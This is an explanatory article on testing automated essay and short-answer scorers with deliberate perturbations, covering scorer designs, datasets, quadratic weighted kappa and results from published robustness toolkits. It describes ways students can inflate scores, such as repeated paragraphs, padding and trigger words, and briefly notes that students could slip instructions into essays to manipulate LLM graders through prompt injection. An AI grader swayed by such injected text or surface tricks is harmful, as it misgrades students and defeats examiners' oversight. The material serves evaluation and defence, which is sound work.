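# Adversarial robustness testing of neural essay and short-answer scoring models

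## How automated scorers work and what a robustness test measures

Automated essay scoring (AES) uses software, usually trained to match human raters, to score essays. Automatic short-answer grading (ASAG) is the related task of judging whether an answer of a few words or sentences has the right content. Ellis Page described the first essay scorer, Project Essay Grade, in 1966, and testing companies now use such systems in admissions tests and state school exams. A robustness test changes a student's text in a way that should lower the mark or leave it alone, then checks whether the software responds as a competent reader would. Researchers call such a deliberate, rule-based change a perturbation.

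How a scorer should respond depends on the construct, the ability that the test's makers want to measure. Anything else that affects the score is construct-irrelevant. For example, essay rubrics commonly count spelling, so an essay full of misspellings should lose marks. Short-answer rubrics in science commonly ignore spelling, so the same misspellings should not affect the score.

### Four kinds of scorer

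Suppose a ninth-grader writes 200 words in favour of banning phones in class. The essay takes a clear position, gives one reason and one anecdote, misspells three words and has no conclusion. Human raters might give it a 3 on a scale of 1 to 6.

A feature-based engine scores an essay using measurements that people chose in advance. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Page's program used word count, sentence length and punctuation. E-rater is the engine of Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE test for graduate admissions. ETS's *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (2014) lists eleven e-rater features. Nine cover aspects of writing quality such as grammar, organisation and lexical complexity, and two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same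 question. For the phone essay, the engine would record values such as three spelling errors and a low value for development, multiply each by a weight and add the results. The weights come from a regression, a statistical fit to essays that people have already scored.

CRASE5, the scoring engine of the American testing organisation ACT, computes 39 features and feeds them to a gradient-boosted regression. This model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, whereas e-rater uses a single weighted sum. The output is a decimal, such as 3.4. *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) explains how the decimal becomes a whole number. If human raters gave 4% of the training essays a score of 1, the lowest 4% of the predictions become 1s, and so on up the scale.

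Nobody picks the features in a neural network trained from scratch. One example is Taghipour and Ng's network, one of the five scorers tested in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020). It first replaces each word of the phone essay with a list of numbers. The lists then pass in order through a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, whose state at each word depends on the words before it. The network averages those states over the whole essay, and a last layer turns the average into a score. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the human scores, so most of what it has learned about good writing comes from a few thousand marked essays.

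A fine-tuned transformer scorer starts as a pretrained language model, usually BERT, which has already learned a good deal of English by filling in blanked-out words in a large body of text. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (Ormerod and Kwako, 2024) describes the standard way to convert such a model into a scorer. The builder removes the layer that predicts the missing word, attaches a new layer with random starting values, and trains the model further on scored essays. With one output per score point, the model produces six probabilities for the phone essay, perhaps 0.5 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 4, and the score with the highest probability is assigned. Some builders prefer a single numerical output.

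An LLM grader needs no scored essays. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) includes the instructions for one such grader. They tell the model to act as an expert grader for grades 6 to 12 and to give a score for overall quality from 1 to 6 and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, with no explanation. A second message supplies the student's grade level, the assignment and the essay. The model then generates the score as text, such as a 3 with a confidence of 65. Because the model receives the grader's instructions and the student's words as one stream of text, a student can try to slip in an instruction (prompt injection), an attack that doesn't apply to the older scorers.

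The last two kinds now overlap. *The Order Matters* (2026) fine-tunes LLaMA, a generative model from Meta, on scored essays. Ormerod and Kwako had earlier done the same with four small open models, which scored essays adequately but not as well as the best classifiers of the time.

### How short-answer grading differs

*Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?* (Higgins, Brew and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from a British science test, which asks why some wildflowers are highly scented with brightly coloured petals. The rubric answer is "To attract insects". A pupil who writes "so insecs come" earns the mark despite the misspelling, but a well-written page about meadows that never mentions attracting insects does not.

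Some early systems used patterns that people wrote by hand for each question. Others measured how closely an answer resembled one or more reference answers. A third approach learns from answers that people have already marked, by finding which words and letter sequences go with which mark. This approach works well. In a 2012 competition with 256 teams, the winner wrote many question-specific patterns by hand and reached an average agreement with human raters of 0.747 (on the kappa measure explained below), while the runner-up used word features alone and reached 0.739. But a grader that records only which words occur cannot distinguish "petals attract insects" from "insects attract petals".

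LLM graders take the rubric in the prompt, sometimes with a few marked answers as examples. *S-GRADES* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Jiang and Bosch in which these examples helped more than asking the model to reason step by step. Agreement still ranged from 0.45 to 0.82 depending on the question.

### Which scorers are in use in 2025 and 2026

Test companies have moved more cautiously than researchers. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, find that some providers leave the final score to human raters and some use only features that people define. The Duolingo English Test uses language models, but confines each model-derived rating to one component of writing, and the rating can affect the total only through that component. Duolingo says that automated models produce its scores, which are then reviewed.

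ACT has used its engine since October 2022 to supply one of the two scores for some essays, and proposed CRASE5 for use from September 2025. The scoring itself is still feature-based, but neural networks screen the essays. One network compares each essay with the question and flags it if the similarity is too low (off topic) or too high (copied from the question). Responses under 25 words go to two human scorers, because the engine can score a flawless eight-word sentence like a top essay.

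Research has largely shifted to LLM graders. Li and colleagues collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 and found GPT-4 in 32 of them and GPT-3.5 in 22, both now old models. Fine-tuned transformers were the norm in the field when Ormerod and Kwako wrote in 2024, and people still build feature-based scorers, such as the open-source *ArguLens* (2026). Networks trained from scratch now serve mostly as a point of comparison. They matter here because they were three of the five scorers in Kabra and colleagues' toolkit, and findings about them may not carry over to an LLM grader.

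### The main data sets

| Data set | Size | Task | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 12,978 essays, 8 questions | 2 argumentative, 4 source-based, 2 narrative | Differ by question, from 0–3 up to 0–60 |
| ASAP-SAS | 17,043 training answers, 10 questions | Short answers in science, biology and English | 0–2 or 0–3 |
| PERSUADE 2.0 | 25,996 essays, 15 questions | Argumentative; 8 questions independent, 7 with a source text | 1–6 |

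ASAP stands for the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a pair of competitions that the Hewlett Foundation funded in 2012. Average essay length ranges from about 100 to 700 words, depending on the question. The organisers never released the human scores for the test portion, so researchers divide the remaining essays into parts and test on each part in turn, which makes studies harder to compare. Published score ranges also differ. For the two narrative questions, Kabra and colleagues list 0–30 and 0–60, while Ormerod and Kwako list 2–24 and 10–60. This matters because Kabra and colleagues report score changes as a percentage of the range, so the same change in points looks smaller on a wider range. Crossley, Baffour and colleagues (2025) have since published ASAP 2.0, with about 25,000 source-based essays and consistent rubrics, in *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing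 quality*.

ASAP-SAS, the short-answer half, holds 27,367 answers, including its two held-out portions. The average answer length ranges from 23 to 59 words, depending on the question. Human raters agree almost perfectly on some questions (0.97) and much less on others (0.74). Some of these figures were so high that Higgins and colleagues wondered whether the two raters had always worked independently. Researchers still use the set. *RubricWorld* (2026), for example, tests LLM graders on the first of its ten questions and limits its claims to that question.

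PERSUADE 2.0 is the cleanest of the three for essay work because all its essays are scored on the same scale. Students in grades 6 to 12 across the United States wrote the essays. According to *Content vs. Form* (2026), trained raters scored them double-blind, and a third rater settled disagreements.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Nearly every study in the field reports quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With $N$ possible scores,

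$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays to which the human gave score $i$ and the machine gave score $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if both kept the same totals for each score but assigned the scores to essays at random. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

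Suppose a human and a machine each score ten essays from 1 to 3. The human gives three 1s, four 2s and three 3s. The machine matches seven of these scores and misses three by one point each, turning a 1 into a 2, a 2 into a 1 and a 3 into a 2. Its totals are therefore three 1s, five 2s and two 3s. A one-point miss has weight 1/4 and a two-point miss has weight 1, so the weighted sum of the misses is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. With the same totals, chance would produce an average of 5 one-point misses and 1.5 two-point misses, for a weighted sum of 5 × 1/4 + 1.5 = 2.75. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the two sums, 1 − 0.75/2.75, or about 0.73.

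If the machine instead gives that last essay a 1, where the human gave a 3, it still matches the human score on seven of the ten essays. But the numerator doubles to 1.5, the denominator becomes 3.0, and QWK drops to 0.50.

An automated scorer customarily needs an agreement of at least 0.70 with human raters before live use. CRASE5 was tested on 5,128 essays that were not used in its training. For "Ideas and Analysis", the first of ACT's four writing scores, its agreement with each of two human raters was 0.85, while the two raters' agreement with each other was 0.83.

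### Why high agreement says little about manipulated essays

A scorer that only counted words would agree fairly well with human raters, who tend to give longer essays higher marks. It might even have the same QWK as a scorer that somehow weighed the argument itself. Ordinary essays can't be used to tell the two apart, because their length and quality mostly rise together. Pasting the middle paragraph of the phone essay in three more times would raise the word counter's score but should not raise the other scorer's.

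The same holds for any proxy, a measurable property that accompanies quality but isn't quality itself. The scorer agrees with raters as long as the proxy tracks what they care about. Higgins and colleagues warned that this link will break when it matters, because test-takers who study a test for easy marks will write answers that have the surface features but lack the substance. Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, likewise treats a close match with human scores as insufficient reason to trust a scorer.

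The way companies compute agreement makes this worse. ACT excluded responses that human scorers had marked as invalid, such as those that were off topic, copied from the question or random typing, from both its training and validation sets. These were under 1% of the total, and there are sound reasons to exclude them. But a QWK of 0.85 on the remaining essays describes the engine's behaviour only on essays that students wrote in good faith.

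In an early ETS experiment, *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writing experts to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low, and gave them a description of how the engine worked. Twenty-seven people, including linguistics professors, students and ETS's own assessment specialists, produced 63 essays. Two trained readers who did not know each writer's aim also scored the essays on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6, with 0 for essays off the topic. Of 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 scored higher with e-rater than with the readers, three of them by three points or more and six by only half a point. Attempts to score too low worked in 10 of 24 cases. The largest gaps came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times. Because the writers chose their own tricks, the success rate doesn't measure how often real examinees would fool e-rater.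 A comparison with the same team's study of ordinary essays is more informative. E-rater came within a point of human raters 93% of the time on ordinary essays but only about 65% of the time on the trick essays, while the human readers' agreement with each other fell only from 99% to 92%. Later versions of e-rater flag such repetition and send the essay to human raters.

### Overstability and oversensitivity

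Let $f(r)$ be the score of the original response and $f(r')$ its score after a change. A scorer is overstable if $f(r')$ stays close to $f(r)$ even though the text has changed a lot, as when song lyrics replace a quarter of the phone essay and it still gets a 3. A scorer is oversensitive if the score changes a lot even though the text has barely changed, as when replacing "ban" with "forbid" lowers the score from 3 to 2. One scorer can have both faults, and Kabra and colleagues object to QWK partly because it does not reveal either.

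The amount of text changed is only a rough guide to how much the score should change. Swapping the order of two independent reasons moves half the words in an essay but may deserve no penalty, while inserting "not" into the thesis sentence changes one word and can ruin the argument. Calling a model overstable or oversensitive therefore always requires people to judge what score the altered essay deserves.

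The much larger machine learning literature on adversarial examples mostly concerns the opposite situation. In the standard case, someone alters a few pixels in a photograph of a bus, and the model labels it an ostrich, even though a person sees no difference and the correct label is still "bus". In most tests of essay scorers, the alteration changes the correct score, but the model's output stays the same. Human raters consulted by Kabra and colleagues noticed the alterations at once, while the models' scores mostly failed to reflect them.

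Visible attacks like these, such as pasting a paragraph twice, need no technical skill. They fail as soon as a person reads the essay, so the human score that ACT keeps alongside CRASE5 gives partial protection. ACT brings in a third rater only when the two scores differ by more than a point, so an essay that gains a single point from the engine this way keeps it.

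## Human judgements of what a changed essay should score

When pasting a paragraph into an essay raises its score by a point, a tester has to decide what the longer essay should have scored before calling the increase an error. Data sets such as ASAP include human scores for the original essays but not for altered versions. Testers have therefore used one of four standards: no change, a drop of unspecified size, a drop of a specified size, or a score of zero.

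### Which standard suits which alteration

A score should stay the same when an alteration affects only features the test is not meant to measure. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, apply this standard to a situational judgement test, in which students explain how they would handle a scenario such as a quarrel between two friends who lead a group project. The test measures skills such as collaboration, so misspellings and clumsy sentences should not affect the score.

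The same standard suits small edits to short answers, provided that the edit preserves the meaning. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) added typos, stray characters, extra words and synonyms to student answers and checked whether an LLM grader still matched the original marks. Synonyms reduced agreement most. But in the two answers that the paper examines from those counted as wrongly rejected, the new word had changed the meaning or broken the grammar. Where the meaning changed, the grader was right to reject the answer because the original mark no longer applied.

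Requiring only that the score fall, by any amount, suits damage whose seriousness varies from essay to essay, such as pasted song lyrics or missing sentences. Kabra and colleagues use this standard for most of their toolkit, but it is weak, because a scorer passes even if it takes off only a hundredth of a point. In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) also predict only the direction of the change. They derive it from the rubrics of four English tests and one research data set, so some of their edits, such as correcting errors, should raise the score. They object that earlier alterations did not target the features that matter in essay scoring and did not hold other features constant. Deleting random sentences, for example, shortens an essay, removes evidence and breaks transitions at once, so a lower score doesn't show which change caused it.

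A test can specify how far a score should fall only if someone scores the altered texts or the mark scheme awards marks for countable points. This takes more work, but it shows when a model penalises a change too little or too harshly.

A text with nothing to credit, such as gibberish or an essay on another subject, should score zero. Under the *GCSE Biology Paper 2F Mark scheme* from AQA, an English exam board, examiners give no marks to an answer with nothing relevant in it. An engine can meet this standard by withholding a score. In ETS's *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, automatic flags for problems such as repetition, irrelevance and unsuitable length caught most of the essays that human raters had scored 0, including 96% of those on general issues and 93% of those analysing an argument.

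Some researchers extend this standard to texts that still contain much that deserves credit. *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019), the source of the BERT scorer in Kabra and colleagues' toolkit, describes a system that gives "extremely low marks" to both off-topic essays and essays with shuffled sentences, though most people are far more lenient about shuffling.

### A survey of 200 people

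Kabra and colleagues surveyed 200 people to find out how far the scores of altered essays should fall. They tested eight of the toolkit's 15 alterations, chosen partly by how the models' scores had changed (one condition was a mean rise above 10%). One group of participants saw each original essay with its score and scored only the altered version, while the other group scored both versions. Participants who thought the scores should differ chose reasons from a list of rubric terms such as relevance and organisation.

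| Alteration | Average fall in score | People who lowered the score | People who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled sentences | 24.2% | 68.6% | 14.5% |
| Broken grammar | 39.5% | 91.3% | 6.2% |
| Repeated sentences | 15.6% | 71.6% | 13.6% |
| False statements added | 23.9% | 79.9% | 10.6% |
| True but unrelated statements added | 29.2% | 88.6% | 8.6% |
| Song lyrics added | 32.8% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
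| Related Wikipedia sentences added | 38.2% | 87.2% | 11.3% |
| Random sentences deleted | 38.2% | 87.2% | 11.3% |

Kabra and colleagues' table shows that, for every alteration, most people lowered the score and the average fell. Between 3% and 15% of people raised the score, depending on the alteration. For shuffled sentences, 14.5% raised it and another 16.9% left it unchanged, so nearly a third of participants did not lower it. These figures contradict the statement elsewhere in the paper that all the annotators scored the altered response below the original every time.

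The last two rows have the same three figures. Adding relevant sentences and deleting random ones are such different changes that a copying error seems likely, so at least one of the rows is doubtful.

It is also unclear whether the percentages refer to the original score or to the whole scale. According to the table's caption, they refer to the original score. On a scale of 1 to 6, shuffling would then take an essay from 4 to about 3, or from 2 to about 1.5. But the paper's introduction describes human reductions of three to four points on a scale of 1 to 10. The average cut across the eight rows is 30%, which is that large only for an essay at the very top of the scale. The introduction makes more sense if the percentages refer to the whole scale, which is how Kabra and colleagues report the machines' changes. Until someone resolves this, subtracting the machine figures from the human ones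 is risky. The same doubt applies to the training experiment, in which the team used the drops in human scores to set target scores.

The survey differs from an exam in other ways. Kabra and colleagues give the participants' ages and education but mention no training in the rubric. Participants saw both the original and the altered essay, which makes an alteration easy to spot, whereas an examiner who sees only a shuffled essay may think a disorganised student wrote it. The table pools the two groups, so the effect of seeing the original score is unknown. It also gives one figure per alteration, although the toolkit changed between 10% and 25% of an essay's length, and a single line of lyrics presumably deserves a smaller penalty than a quarter of a page.

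Participants took off more points for true statements than for false ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, since both are off the subject and the false ones are also wrong. Participants cited relevance as a main reason in both cases, so they may have reacted to the interruption without checking the facts. The choice of falsehoods may also have contributed, because they came from a web page of fake facts that people tend to remember as true.

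### Two experts asked only for a direction

In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) asked two raters, each with more than five years' experience in language testing, to compare 50 altered samples from each kind of test with the originals. The raters said only whether the score should change and, if so, in which direction, because the researchers reasoned that such answers would be more objective than scores. The overstability tests included shuffled text, essays with many words deleted, false facts and machine-generated gibberish. The oversensitivity tests added universal triggers, which are short strings of words that shift a model's score on most essays.

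On every overstability test except one, both raters always said the score should fall. The paper reports a kappa of 1.0 for these tests, but kappa is undefined when both raters give the same single answer throughout, because chance agreement is then also perfect. The figure is best read as 100% agreement. On the remaining test, which replaced words with similar ones, the raters recommended a lower score in 78% of cases, with a kappa of 0.85. For the trigger words, they recommended only a small fall because so little of the essay had changed.

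The experts all agreed that shuffling should lower the score, but only 68.6% of the survey participants lowered it. Expertise may explain part of the gap. The form of the question also matters, because a rater can answer "lower" for a trivial loss, while a person who has to give a number may decide that the loss isn't worth a point. Another difference is that Singla and colleagues shuffled words as well as sentences. Their raters often commented that they could not understand the altered text, which few readers would say of intact sentences in a new order.

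An auditor can use the expert check to conclude that a scorer moved a score in the wrong direction, but not that it deducted too little. The survey addresses the size of the drop, but its participants were untrained and its units are uncertain. Neither paper describes mixing in unaltered pairs, so neither shows how often people lower a score only because they expect a defect. The readers in Powers and colleagues' e-rater study did not know the writers' aims, which is closer to exam conditions, but the trick essays had no original versions against which to measure a drop.

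Even trained raters can't establish the size of a fall from a single essay. In an ETS study of 10,648 GRE essays on general issues, the scores of two independent raters correlated at 0.77 and had a standard deviation of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. The difference between two raters' scores for the same untouched essay therefore has a standard deviation of roughly

$$0.93 \times \sqrt{2(1 - 0.77)} \approx 0.63 \text{ points}$$

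If the survey's 15.6% for repeated sentences is a percentage of the original score, an essay scored 3 would drop to about 2.5, a smaller change than this ordinary disagreement between raters. Averaging over 40 essays, with one rater scoring each original and another scoring its altered version, would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.1 points, enough to measure the average drop. Altered essays may need larger samples, because Powers and colleagues' readers agreed less often on trick essays than raters did on ordinary ones.

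### Measures for an audit

An auditor who has chosen a standard still has to summarise many score changes. Kabra and colleagues define five measures. With $f(r)$ for the original score, $f(r')$ for the score after the change and $N$ for the number of essays in the test set, they are:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Share raised, $N_{pos}$ | Number of essays with $f(r') > f(r)$, divided by $N$ |
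| Share lowered, $N_{neg}$ | Number of essays with $f(r') < f(r)$, divided by $N$ |
| Mean rise, $\mu_{pos}$ | Sum of all the rises, divided by $N$ |
| Mean fall, $\mu_{neg}$ | Sum of all the falls, divided by $N$ |
| Spread, $\sigma$ | Standard deviation of the score changes over all $N$ essays |

Suppose an auditor pastes song lyrics into five essays, and a scorer that uses a scale of 1 to 6 responds like this:

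| Essay | Original score | Score with lyrics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| D | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The mean change is zero, as it would be for a scorer that ignored the lyrics. But 60% of the scores rose and 20% fell. The squared changes add up to 12, so the spread is $\sqrt{12/5}$, or about 1.55 points. Pasting in lyrics raised three students' scores and severely lowered one student's, and an auditor who looked only at the mean would miss both faults.

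Other studies summarise their results with means. Wang and colleagues average the score change over all essays. Walsh and Ivan report standardised mean differences. When they appended a sentence restating the scenario, the mean score rose only from 3.11 to 3.12. This is good evidence against a general bias towards longer answers, but some scores may still have risen while others fell.

The published formulas for mean rise and mean fall divide by all $N$ essays, including those that moved the other way or not at all. In the example, the three rises total 3 points and the single fall is also 3 points, so both measures equal 3/5, or 0.6. Dividing by $N$ is convenient because mean rise minus mean fall then gives the mean change. But Kabra and colleagues describe the measures as mean differences for the "positively impacted" and "negatively impacted" samples, which most readers would take to mean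 averages over those essays alone. Calculated that way, the mean rise is 1 point and the mean fall is 3.

Their results suggest that they may have calculated it the second way. For one network, 8.6% of essays with added text scored higher, and the mean rise was 6.1% of the score range. If the 6.1% were an average over all essays, the few that rose would have gained about 71% of the range each (6.1 divided by 0.086), or about 3.5 points on a scale of 1 to 6. Added text is unlikely to raise scores that much. Anyone who reuses these measures should state the denominator.

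The standard determines how to read the measures. If the score should not change, both shares and the spread should be close to zero. If any fall is acceptable, the share of scores lowered should be close to 100%. If the standard states how far the score should fall, the auditor needs to compare each essay's change with its target. If the altered essay should score zero, the auditor needs its actual score, because a drop from 5 to 3 is large but still gives gibberish a passing score.

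### Hard cases

If a student pastes the whole phone essay in twice in a writing test, a reader has good grounds to lower the mark for organisation, but raters could reasonably differ on how much. One may see padding, while another may assume a pasting mistake and mark only the first copy. Repetition drew the smallest average fall in score in the survey, and some participants who raised the score cited clarity. In a science short answer, the mark should stay the same because the copy adds nothing to credit and contradicts nothing.

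Duplication is harder to judge in Walsh and Ivan's test. They class a duplicated response as meaningless text and treat organisation as irrelevant, which implies that the score should not change. Yet their scorer's mean score fell from 3.11 to 2.82, and they took this as a sign that precise answers matter. The penalty is defensible only if the test is meant to measure clear expression. Arguably it is, since their definition of interpersonal skills includes communicating clearly, but then organisation can't be wholly irrelevant.

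Whether a true but irrelevant fact should lower the score also depends on the test. Kabra and colleagues, for example, insert a definition of aerobic exercise into an essay about the mood of a memoir. The essay should lose marks if the rubric covers relevance and organisation. In a biology exam, AQA tells examiners to ignore irrelevant points in longer answers. Examiners using Cambridge International's *Co-ordinated Sciences 0973/04 Paper 4 Theory (Extended) Mark Scheme* (2022) ignore even wrong science if it is irrelevant to the question. It is therefore a mistake for a short-answer grader to lower the mark for the exercise sentence, but not for an essay scorer.

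Kabra and colleagues hold that deleting the conclusion must lower an essay's score, but their survey did not test this. In AQA's biology paper, the effect appears to depend on the question. One question asks for an evaluation of a contraceptive device. The band for 3 or 4 marks requires a conclusion consistent with the reasoning, while answers in the band for 1 or 2 marks may not reach one. Deleting the conclusion from a 4-mark answer could therefore lower it to 2 marks. But AQA also tells examiners to choose the band that fits best overall, so another examiner could reasonably give a detailed evaluation 3. A different question, on how a snake evolved by natural selection, asks only for a logically linked explanation, so deleting a closing summary there should not lower the score.

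Automatic deletion removes an essay's last lines, whatever they contain. The phone essay has no conclusion, so if it ends with its only anecdote, the program would remove evidence, and any fall in the score would not measure the effect of losing a conclusion.

How much shuffling harms an essay depends on how much its order mattered. One answer in Kabra and colleagues' toolkit explains how the setting affected a cyclist, with points that begin "One way", "Another reason" and "Finally". The shuffled version opens with "Another reason", so any reader can see that something is wrong. An essay that lists independent reasons without such signposts may lose nothing, and shuffling could even put its best reason first. Some ASAP questions draw answers of only four or five sentences, and a random shuffle of four sentences restores the original order one time in 24. For such essays, an unchanged score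 can be correct. A scorer that gave every shuffled essay a mark near zero would probably also give unfairly low marks to honest students who organise their work badly.

Whether a misspelling should lower the score usually depends on what the test is meant to assess. Cambridge International's science examiners judge spelling only when the question specifically assesses it, and AQA's accept phonetic spellings of scientific terms. Both boards make an exception when a misspelling could be confused with another technical term. Cambridge International gives the example of ethane and ethene, where one wrong letter names a different chemical and should lose the mark. A program that inserts random typos can't distinguish this error from a harmless one, so someone has to check the altered answers before treating every lost mark as a fault in the grader.

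When Walsh and Ivan simulated heavy misspelling by corrupting 30% of the characters, their scorer's mean score fell only to 2.98, although they concede that such text may be barely legible to a person. They consider the small drop desirable because it lets students take the test without focusing on spelling. But a human examiner can't give credit for text that nobody can read, and Cambridge International requires the meaning to be unambiguous. So the scorer did what the construct calls for, and arguably more than a competent reader could have.

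Finally, suppose a medical question asks for the most likely diagnosis, which is appendicitis, and a student writes "appendicitis or kidney stones". The question tests whether the student can choose, so the answer should get no mark. AQA's rule is "right + wrong = wrong", and Cambridge International treats two contradictory responses as a single incorrect one. If the question asked for conditions a doctor should rule out, both might earn credit. Examiners could reasonably disagree about "appendicitis, less likely kidney stones", which names a second condition but commits to the first.

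The two boards' rules differ when a question asks for several items. In AQA's example, a student asked to name two planets writes "Neptune, Mars, Moon". One error cancels one correct answer, so the student gets 1 mark out of 2. Under Cambridge International's rule, the first two responses count and the examiner may ignore a later wrong one that doesn't contradict them, so the same answer could get both marks. For "Neptune, Sun, Mars, Moon", AQA awards 0, while Cambridge International's rule appears to allow 1. A tester who adds a wrong item to the end of a correct list therefore needs to know which board's rule applies before deciding whether the grader made an error.

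## Experiments that add, delete, shuffle or replace essay text

One ASAP essay argues that libraries should keep books that some readers find offensive. Kabra and colleagues deleted its opening lines and ran it through their five scorers again. Two scorers lowered its score by a point, two raised it by a point, and one left it unchanged.

The five scorers' results differ about as much across the whole toolkit. The team posted the toolkit in 2020 and published it at a data science conference in 2022. The scorers date from 2013 to 2019, so the results show how systems of that period behaved.

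### The fifteen alterations

| Group | Alterations | Source of the material |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Related Wikipedia sentences, unrelated Wikipedia sentences, song lyrics, speeches, true statements, false statements, sentences from the reading passage, repeated sentences | Wikipedia, 58,000 English songs, eight speeches by public figures, lists of real and fake facts, the question's source text, the essay itself |
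| Delete | First sentences, last sentences, random sentences | None |
| Modify | Broken grammar, synonyms, shuffled sentences | Grammar rules, a list of abbreviations, the WordNet dictionary |
| Generate | A whole essay of gibberish | The BABEL generator |

Some of these programs damage the text more than their names suggest. The grammar program swaps articles, breaks subject-verb agreement, and adds texting abbreviations, so "Anita is going to the park for a walk" becomes "anita go 2 an park 4 the walk". The synonym program replaces a random word in each sentence without regard to context. It turns a "happy man" into a "grinning man", for example, so it is more a test of misused words than of vocabulary.

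When adding or deleting text, Kabra and colleagues aimed to change the essay's length by 10, 15, 20 or 25%, and also by 5% in one analysis. They made these changes at the start, in the middle or at the end. Shuffling doesn't change the length, so the paper's "as much as 25%" doesn't describe every test. Percentage targets are also imprecise for short essays. Answers to question 4 average 109 words in 4.5 sentences, so a typical sentence is about 22% of the answer, which is too long for a 10% target.

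### How the five scorers responded

The team altered 2,600 essays. In the table, "raised" is the share of altered essays that scored higher than their originals. The table gives the sizes of rises and falls as percentages of the score range.

| Scorer | Additions | Deletions | Grammar, synonyms and order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE (feature-based) | Mean rise 12%, mean fall 6.2% | Small changes | Over half raised |
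| LSTM network | 8.6% raised; mean rise 6.1%, mean fall 27% | 8.5% raised; mean rise 5.9%, mean fall 26.4% | About 11% raised; mean rise 6%, mean fall 23% |
| SKIPFLOW | Mean rise 8.7%, mean fall 6.9% | Small changes | Over half raised |
| Memory network | About 50% raised; mean rise about 30% | 54% raised; mean rise 30%, mean fall 22% | Over half raised |
| BERT | Charted without figures | Mostly lowered, with larger changes than the LSTM's | Half or fewer raised |

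EASE is an open-source engine that placed third of 154 teams in the ASAP competition. Its features include word sequences, parts of speech and overlap with the words of the question. The score increases were mostly small, although EASE raised the scores of 82% of altered essays on average, which looks like the worst result of the five. In the analysis by position, the increases were less than 5% of the score range, or a quarter of a point on a scale of 1 to 6. Such changes often disappear when the score is rounded to a whole number. EASE's rounded score did not change in three of the published examples (missing opening lines, missing random sentences and broken grammar).

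EASE also raised the scores of shortened essays, so length does not fully explain the rises. Kabra and colleagues report that three of the five scorers raised the scores of more than half of the essays whose endings had been deleted. Since the LSTM and BERT scorers lowered most scores after deletions, the three must be EASE, SKIPFLOW and the memory network. Kabra and colleagues infer that the models are poor at checking for a proper conclusion. But they also found that deleting random sentences raised scores slightly more often than deleting the ending did, so the rises may be unrelated to the missing conclusion.

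SKIPFLOW is a neural network designed to capture coherence. It compares its internal states at different points in the essay, which should make it good at detecting when one sentence doesn't follow from another. Its scores changed about as little as EASE's, and it scored more than half of the essays higher after they were altered with broken grammar, synonyms or shuffled sentences. This is a poor result for such a model, although the figure pools the three alterations and so doesn't prove that shuffling alone raised scores.

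The memory network keeps marked sample essays for each score and compares a new essay with them. Its scores changed substantially but in no consistent direction. In the position analysis, 49.2% of scores rose by an average of 23.5% of the range, and the other half fell by about as much. On a scale of 1 to 6, a student who pads an essay is about equally likely to gain or lose marks, and the change is more than a point on average.

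Kabra and colleagues conclude that the models are "highly overstable". That description fits EASE and SKIPFLOW but not the memory network, whose scores swung widely, or the LSTM network, whose scores fell by about a quarter of the score range.

None of the five models' scores appeared to depend on whether an added sentence belonged in the essay. Lyrics, speeches and unrelated encyclopedia text had about the same effect as related encyclopedia text. The related sentences were chosen at random from articles on the topic, so they may have done very little to improve the essay. A fairer test of relevance would add a sentence that supports the student's argument.

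True statements did slightly better than false ones with all five scorers. Kabra and colleagues attribute this to the word representations that most of the models take as input, which carry some information about how words go together in ordinary text. But the true and false statements came from different lists and also differ in vocabulary and style. Comparing true and false versions of the same added sentence, with only one fact changed, would isolate the effect of truth.

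The team also tested the effect of extra length separately from the effect of wrong words. They added text in two ways, one that kept the essay at its original length and one that made it longer. When the essay became longer, the share of scores that went up was 12% higher for text added at the start and 7% higher for text added at the end, but did not change for text added in the middle. The sizes of the score increases and decreases hardly changed.

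### Why the LSTM network lowered nearly everything

The LSTM network raised the scores of only about 7% of altered essays on average, and Kabra and colleagues rate it the best of the five models, which it is on their measures. But adding text lowered its scores by a net 21% or 24% of the range, depending on which denominator the team used. Both figures amount to more than a point on a scale of 1 to 6.

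A model could produce this result without understanding the essays. In the human survey, people's penalties depended on the kind of damage, and they penalized broken grammar about two and a half times as heavily as repeated sentences. The network's mean falls were 27% for additions, 26% for deletions and 23% for modifications, which are remarkably similar for such different kinds of damage, though averaging over groups of tests may hide some variation. The amount of altered text also made little difference. Over all five scorers, raising the share of altered text from 5% to 25% increased the mean fall by only about a third.

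Deletions lowered scores as often as additions did, even though they left only the student's own sentences. This is hard to square with the idea that the network may simply mark down unfamiliar input, such as a politician's speech in the middle of an essay, which was presumably absent from the student essays it trained on. Length can't be the common cause, because additions lengthen an essay and deletions shorten it.

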